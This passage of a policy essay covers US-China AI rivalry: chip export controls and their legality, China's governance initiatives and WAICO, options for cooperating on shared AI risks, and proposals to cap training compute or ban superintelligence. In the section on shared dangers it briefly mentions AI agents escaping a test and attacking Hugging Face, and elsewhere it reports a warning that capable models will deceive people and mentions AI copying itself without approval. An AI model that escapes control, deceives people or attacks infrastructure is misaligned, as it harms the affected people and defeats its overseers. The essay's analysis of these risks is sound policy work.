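Defenders can reply that the payment does not buy a licence. The seller still has to meet the performance, volume and screening conditions, and Trump refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China even though the company pressed him to. He has compared a weakened Blackwell to the fighter jets that the United States sometimes sells abroad. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also compared chips to arms, but to argue that Congress should oversee chip sales as it oversees missile sales. Neither comparison fits China well, because the United States does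 not sell it fighter jets or missiles.

The refusal on Blackwell is good evidence that some chips are not for sale at any price. The H200 case is less reassuring. Its safety conditions may still be sensible, but officials wrote them for a sale that Trump had already promised. He announced the sale and the percentage in December, and BIS published the conditions five weeks later, with limits that fit two existing products. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), wrote that the licensing policy reflected deals Trump had negotiated with industry leaders.

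### Is the charge legal?

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a charge on the value of exported cargo because it was a tax rather than a payment for services. The H20 arrangement looks vulnerable on both grounds, since the government asked for a percentage of export sales and provided no service except the licence. The defence that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, with no regulation forcing them to, is weak if the companies could not have obtained licences otherwise.

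The H200 tariff is easier to defend in court. The constitutional ban covers exports, and customs officers collect this duty on imports. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a president to use section 232 to charge fees on imported oil. But for H200s sold to China, the import and the export are two parts of the same journey. Nvidia can ship the chip directly from Taiwan to most other foreign customers without paying the tariff, but the January rule gives it a realistic chance of a licence for China only if the chip passes through the United States. A court would have to decide whether the place of collection matters more than the destination of the chips. Nvidia pays the duty and would be an obvious plaintiff, but it depends on the same government for its licences.

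## Beijing's case for self-reliance and human control of AI

Beijing has let in only a small share of the older American chips that Washington has licensed for sale to China. Chinese officials want their country's AI to run on hardware that no foreign government can withhold. They also say that AI must remain under human control and that every country has a right to develop it.

### Development and security

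The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the main statement of China's position. It asks governments to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover a faulty model, a hacked power grid or a threat to Communist Party rule. Officials also pair development with security when they discuss food, energy and finance. The pairing commits a government to reducing a technology's dangers without giving up the growth it brings.

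On safety, the initiative calls for risk-based testing, for AI that always remains under human control, and for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Bessent listed much the same dangers three years later. On development, the initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. The initiative names no country, but Xi announced it on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip controls.

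China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points. The first four concern opportunities, innovation, industry and infrastructure. Safety comes tenth, with fairly practical proposals that countries share information about AI threats, prepare emergency responses and build a system for testing risks. Elsewhere the plan suggests platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back.

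### Who has a right to AI?

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. He called AI a product of humanity's collective wisdom and warned against "creating new historical injustice". The comparison will be familiar to governments of countries that stayed poor for longer because they industrialised late.

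China argues that a right to develop AI means little if Washington can stop most of the world's advanced chips from reaching a country that cannot make its own. Still, that right does not obviously include a right to buy a particular company's chips, and Beijing itself accepts some limits. In the 2025 plan, it calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources" and does not specify who decides what is sensitive. American officials would say that advanced chips are clearly sensitive.

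In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the sort of measure he had in mind, since it can stop a Malaysian data centre from renting large numbers of chips to a Chinese company with no military business. The US government replies that it cannot reliably tell which Chinese companies have no military business.

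Beijing also invokes security broadly. Its regulators have cited security concerns to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, although this mainly restricts China's own companies. The mineral controls of October 2025 are harder to reconcile with Xi's complaint, because they would have required manufacturers in other countries to obtain Chinese licences.

### The Shanghai organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, warning delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. That November, Xi (2025) told Asia-Pacific leaders in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* that WAICO would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development, rules and technical standards.

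On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. That status fits poorly with China's earlier texts. The 2023 initiative supported discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI, and the 2025 plan called the UN the "main channel".

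Xi made more concrete offers in Shanghai. Over five years, China is to give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and to help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. It will also set up centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, published a plan for international cooperation the same day. The plan covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

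Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, described WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI. She thought the offer might appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and had no part in writing Western rules, but she wanted to see a broader membership before calling it a success. The American AI Exports Program has a similar commercial aim. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, doubted that China would put its promises of diversity above its political preferences. As an example, she said Beijing was unlikely to help Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models.

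### Chip funds, AI Plus and the five-year plan

The best-known source of state money for Chinese chipmaking is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". The government and state-owned investors put about 139 billion yuan into its first round in 2014 and 204 billion into its second in 2019. The third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. That is more than the $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies under the American CHIPS Act, though the sums are not directly comparable because the Big Fund buys shares in companies and seeks a return.

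China's 15th Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030. In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers.

The AI Plus programme covers the use of AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, explained the reasoning at a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026. He said that China's advantage lay in having more factories, more kinds of industry and more cost-conscious owners, and had never been in building the largest model. He added that each percentage point AI adds to a factory's yield becomes profit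 (Asia Times (2026)).

This emphasis on use affects which chips China needs. Training a frontier model takes the best processors available, but weaker ones can often run a finished model (inference). A programme that puts AI into factories and phones therefore creates a large market for chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies can already make.

### Pressure not to buy

Chinese regulators began to discourage purchases of the H20 within days of Washington's decision to allow sales again. Lutnick's remark that Chinese developers should "get addicted" to American technology offended senior officials, according to Notebookcheck, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop placing new orders. The NDRC and the industry ministry also took part. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether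 anyone could track H20s or turn them off remotely (Fortune (2025)). Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors".

China's notices to companies discouraged the use of Nvidia's H20 chips most firmly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Officials also asked Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their orders. Kumar reported in Business Standard that, according to a Reuters source, the authorities feared the paperwork Nvidia collects from buyers for the US government could reveal information about the buyers' clients.

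China has published no proof of a backdoor in the H20. Its worry about tracking is easier to understand, because members of Congress had already proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require it. The security argument also suits China's industrial policy, since any order a company cancels could go to Huawei instead. Public evidence doesn't show whether security or industrial policy mattered more to the officials involved.

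Beijing was more divided over the H200, a much better chip. After Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025, the NDRC and the industry ministry called in companies to ask how many they needed. According to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, officials would treat any purchases as a temporary answer to a shortage of training chips, and these must not undermine self-sufficiency. One proposal would have limited a company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to the Chinese chips it bought, Tom's Hardware reported. By the end of the month, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock (Asia Times).

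In January, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories (The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*, 2026). In July, Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount* that officials planned to relax this by letting some of the largest AI companies buy a small number.

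Washington permitted far more chip purchases than Beijing did. It had approved about ten buyers, each of which could order up to 75,000 chips, for a total of about 750,000. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000, for training only, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

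### Security hawks and development boosters

In the DigiChina forum on the May summit, Lizzi Lee described the dispute as one between "security hawks" and "development boosters". The hawks would accept American chips only as a short-term bridge to a Chinese supply. They fear the dependence on American technology that American supporters of chip sales hope to maintain. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found Chinese commentators who saw H200 sales as an attempt to profit from old technology and make China dependent again.

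In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi of Fudan University in Shanghai raised further objections to the terms of sale. They wrote that sending the chips through the United States for testing had heightened Chinese fears of tampering. They argued that paying the US government a share would let it profit from China's computing infrastructure, and that accepting the arrangement could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. They thought China was unlikely to build critical systems on a supply that another government could interrupt. Washington's repeated policy changes on the H20 in 2025 gave them good reason to think so.

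The case for buying is that Chinese companies need compute now. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Li Qiang and the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, have both said that a lack of Nvidia chips holds back Chinese AI. Rising prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow.

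Most of what outsiders know about this dispute comes from unnamed sources, and the two camps may not correspond to particular ministries. The NDRC, for example, promotes AI throughout the economy but also helps restrict the chips that companies want for it. The hawks have prevailed so far, with exceptions for training when the chip shortage becomes severe.

### Mythos and "loss of control"

Lee thought Beijing's shift from scepticism to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos gave it an incentive to support an agreement on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But she wrote that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably write rules for agents while speeding up their development.

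Mythos cannot explain all of China's interest in safety. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced the model, though he was speaking about future technologies in general. His Shanghai speech in July was the first time he is known to have used "loss of control" for AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute. The two dangers also call for different remedies. China could address much of the threat from an American model in hostile hands by getting a similar model or repairing its own networks, but neither step would help if developers lost control of a system.

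Arcesati warned against assuming that Xi means the same thing as Western safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "controllable" AI can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech described human control as including the preservation of people's judgement and power in an age of AI. But Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati thought might show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

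### China's own rules

China regulates AI services more closely than the US federal government does, mostly to control the content they provide to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

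A technical document of February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Companies need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A model that is very good at breaking into networks could pass these tests.

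Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Under an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the state is to support AI research and better monitor AI's risks, but the amendment leaves the details to other rules.

China addresses the most serious dangers of AI mainly in documents without legal force. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, covers loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It proposes "yellow lines" that give early warning of a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and "red lines" that no model should cross.

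Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in July 2026 that China emphasised the safety of applications and placed "modest requirements" on the underlying models. Schaefer expected this to change soon, with more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

### Testing Beijing's motives

The evidence fits a wish to catch up with American AI companies better than a plan to slow them down, although a country that is behind has an obvious reason to urge caution. Beijing's main proposals ask for wider access to AI and an end to technology barriers, which would speed up Chinese developers and leave American ones free to continue. They don't include a pause or a limit on training compute, as one would expect if Beijing mainly wanted to slow American companies. At the White House in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw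 on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

Beijing almost certainly also wants support from developing countries, since it says so openly in its documents. But it seems to attract them more with access to AI than with safety. On 19 November 2026, the day he spoke to Trump about keeping AI under human control, Xi told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was an engine of growth and encouraged its broad use, without mentioning its dangers (Xi 2026, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community*).

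Lu argued that Chinese leaders gave the safety of foundation models low priority while China's models lagged, and became more active on it as the models approached the frontier. More capable models are more dangerous at home, and a government that has them also gains more from looking responsible abroad. The timing of Beijing's change therefore fits real concern and political calculation equally well, and both may have played a part.

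Decisions that require China to give something up would be better evidence. China could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release and withhold any that fail. It could also report one of its own accidents through the new incident channel, which would be somewhat embarrassing. Arcesati suggested watching whether Xi's words lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

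The restrictions that Chinese regulators are considering on the country's most advanced open models may provide the clearest test of Beijing's motives. Free models win China users and influence around the world, so withholding one would sacrifice some of both. Limits that applied only to foreigners would look like protection of Chinese technology, but safety would be the more likely reason if they also kept a dangerous model from the Chinese public. In Shanghai, Xi reaffirmed his support for open source, which Schaefer took as a sign that China was not yet ready to give it up.

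Chinese commentators question Washington's motives in turn. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted before the September summit that it would produce only "toothless" clauses on risk, because the United States would not compromise on chips or access to technology. He accused Washington of wanting global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. Bessent's wish to spread American values through AI safeguards gives that accusation some support. In September, though, Trump called fears about AI a hoax and told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

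These points about American motives are fair, but they don't establish China's. The Fudan paper proposed judging both governments' sincerity in the AI talks by chips, which it called the most "readily verifiable" measure. Outsiders can count chip shipments, but the count doesn't establish sincerity, because a government could sell no chips and still want to prevent an AI accident, or sell many for the money.

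## The case for competing while cooperating on shared dangers

A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival and still warn it about a runaway AI agent. Many scientists and some officials in both countries want their governments to compete over the technology while cooperating on shared dangers. The two governments don't have to agree about chip sales first, because an accident could hurt both countries whether or not the chips are sold.

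### Who makes the case

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023, and the group has met five times, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The group's warnings have become more immediate. After meeting in Venice in 2024, the scientists wrote about AI that might surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, or sooner (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). In London in April 2026, they focused on terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, who they thought would gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*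 (2026).

Concordia AI, the consultancy that helped write Shanghai's risk framework, explains Chinese safety work to foreigners and brings foreign researchers to Chinese conferences. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), its founder, Brian Tse, urged Washington to take up AI safety with Beijing.

Other experts meet in unofficial "Track II" talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed moving some topics from these talks into the official dialogue. On the American side, Paul Triolo argued in the DigiChina forum that guardrails, crisis channels and defensive cooperation were needed because of Anthropic's Mythos. He suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of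 AI, so that China could join efforts to secure critical infrastructure.

Bessent made the official American case for this approach in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, but that their AI dialogue could guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also wants the United States to keep its lead.

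Xiao doubts that competition and cooperation can coexist so easily. Xiao thinks Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI development as a threat. It should at least, in Xiao's view, avoid new technology restrictions just before talks. BIS's remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit.

### Relative gains

Governments sometimes refuse a deal that would benefit them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained why in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state that fears for its security asks who will gain more, because a rival could later use the larger gain against it. Joseph Grieco put this concern for "relative gains" into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

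U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. Suppose a joint research programme would bring the United States a gain of 4 and China a gain of 6. If k is 1, the programme is worth 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 3, it is worth 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and the United States refuses even though it would have gained from the programme.

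Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern matters less when many countries are involved, because falling behind one partner is then less dangerous. His argument hardly applies to AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

A government's concern that its rival will gain more has almost no effect when both sides gain about the same amount. Two governments that prevent an epidemic both benefit, and neither gets a better AI model. The case for limited cooperation therefore applies to subjects where both sides would lose from an accident and neither would gain much capability from the exchange.

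Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, developed a more detailed test. They asked whether joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a participant the chance to do harm. They applied these four criteria to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | A risk of working with a rival |
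|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government could steer the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build harmful systems or insert a backdoor |
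| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The methods could help a rival get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can be limited to checking claims that a developer has already made, and protocols mostly contain what both sides know. They did not advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, where some projects carry little risk. Their ratings are judgements based on examples, and they left the benefits of cooperation for later research, so cooperating on a subject that looks safe by their criteria might still bring little benefit.

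### Four subjects

Preventing terrorist misuse meets the rule most easily. The London statement proposes that governments require companies that sell custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders. Each country benefits from the other's screening, because a terrorist turned away by an American supplier could otherwise try a Chinese one. Screening also reveals nothing about either country's AI.

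Cooperating on cyberattacks is more difficult. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify types of infrastructure to protect and draw up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. But governments also break into each other's networks, sometimes with the help of criminals or contractors. If one side explained how it detects attacks, it might help the other side's spies avoid detection.

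Crisis communication also meets the rule. Xiao fears that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate before it learned the truth. A warning that an AI agent has escaped from a test gives the other side time to respond without improving its AI. Xiao also reports that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. So a rival country's technology can help in an emergency, although anyone could download this model without going through a government channel.

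Evaluation methods, which Bessent expects the two sides to exchange, can help developers improve models as well as test them, because good testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their models' standing instructions. A detailed test of hacking ability would also give a rival a target to train towards.

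The two governments could more safely compare tests for false or biased answers, but those tests have little to do with the dangers that led to the talks. They could also agree on when developers should test, without sharing the tests. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wants protocols on "what the leading AI dangers are", which would also be a safer form of cooperation.

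Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, fits the rule least well. Both countries would lose if an AI system escaped human control, but a method that makes a model more obedient often makes it more useful too. Developers found this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Armies also want AI agents that reliably follow orders.

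Academic researchers already publish much of their alignment work, so governments lose little by letting them discuss it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Governments face harder decisions about companies' unpublished methods. Bucknall and colleagues thought a country might share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying and improving itself without approval, if the technique revealed no commercial or military secrets.

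### Three Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline". Each was responsible for the arrangements on its own territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The link used a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit (*Hot Line Agreement (1963)*) and carried text, not speech. Both sides encrypted their messages on commercially available machines, so neither had to show the other its secret equipment.

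The hotline required staff, reliable circuits and a shared belief that war could start by mistake, but neither side had to limit or disclose any weapon. President John F. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped for broader agreements. The governments added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement and fax machines under a 1984 agreement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*.

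American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years when the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. In 1967, the US destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required captains to keep clear of naval formations and signal their intentions. Both navies had to give up a form of intimidation, but they could keep as many ships as they liked and sail them where they had before. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, so people who understood ships dealt with most complaints.

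Xiao's negative list would be a similar agreement for cyberspace, restricting conduct but not capabilities. It would be harder to apply, because a captain can see which ship came too close, while investigators may need weeks to trace a cyberattack and may never prove who ordered it.

In the third case the United States shared ideas about the technology itself. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for similar help, fearing that it would reveal too much about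 American warheads. Both decisions fit the sorting rule, and they suggest that safety ideas are easiest to share early, before engineers build them into a secret product.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology come up repeatedly in these works: private companies lead AI development, software is intangible, progress is unusually fast, and compliance is hard to check. Governments also lack an event like the bombing of Hiroshima that would make them agree on the danger.

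These differences weaken all three precedents. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own nuclear forces, but a company will probably be the first to notice an AI accident, and a government cannot warn its rival about something the company has not reported. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know most about advanced models while governments have the power to act in a crisis.

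AI models are also hard to control because they can be copied. The Soviet Union could keep a bomb locked up, but nobody can put a safety lock on a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Agreements on AI may also go out of date quickly. Warships handled in much the same way for decades after 1972, while one OpenAI model solved AISI's hardest network test when its predecessor had not.

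Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control through the Baruch Plan. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same work concluded that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

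### Little but meetings?

Sceptics say, with good reason, that dialogue has produced little except more dialogue. The Biden-era talks led to one narrow commitment on nuclear weapons, after which the two governments held no official AI talks for about two years. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not published clear aims for the new round. International meetings offer little encouragement either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in written consultations before one such meeting in 2026, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' AI capacity above it.

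Cooperation can also lapse on subjects that fully meet the sorting rule, because a common interest in safety may not protect talks from wider disputes. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre near Beijing for nuclear security, which includes keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks.

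Supporters reply that unofficial contacts can outlast such quarrels. NTI and two Chinese organisations held another expert meeting at the same centre in July 2026. Scientists can also take ideas from these meetings to their governments. Andrew Yao, a founder of IDAIS, helps lead China's AI safety institute and has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)). MIRI, a research institute in California, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. Yao's position shows that the scientists have access to officials, though officials may not take their advice.

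The hotline is a better reply. The American and Soviet governments opened it ten weeks after signing the agreement, but their leaders did not use it in a major crisis until the Six-Day War in June 1967. A sceptic in 1966 could have said that it had achieved nothing, but it was at least working by then. In November 2026, by contrast, seven weeks after Trump and Xi endorsed an AI channel, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

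Even a working channel would not affect the competition. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and 1986, though the hotline was in place throughout.

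## The case for limiting the race itself

An incident channel would let Washington and Beijing warn each other about an AI accident, but both could keep building more dangerous systems. Some researchers and politicians want limits on development itself. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, which they think nobody yet knows how to control. They disagree about what could restrain the two countries: a treaty, the fear of sabotage, or pressure from the rest of the world.

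### A cap on training

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to the encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban*. The statement did not specify how governments would enforce a ban.

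MIRI published a detailed plan the next month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. A predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

MIRI's draft limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Unlike TPP, FLOP measures the total work in a training run.

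| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would bar anyone from training another model of that size. People could keep using existing models that the treaty's authorities considered safe.

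Inspectors cannot watch every computer in the world. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at full speed and without a break, they would need two years to do the banned amount of training:

16 × 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

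By comparison, the American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies only above about 750 H100s.

A cap on compute would not stay effective for long by itself, because researchers keep making training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance the most capable general models. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, which would make the research easier for governments to monitor.

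The halt under the draft treaty might last for decades. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its technical staff's decisions. Other countries would have reasons to join, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and the threat of sanctions if they stayed out. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, so the draft suggests that it accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

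### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, the week Xi visited the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

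*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. It lists export controls among the ways to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Most supporters of chip controls in Congress want to keep American companies ahead, whereas this bill would stop those companies too.

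The bill's wording is a problem. The sponsors' one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds them. The bill also bans any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) pointed out that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already use.

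The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump could still veto it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

### Would a treaty bind only the honest?

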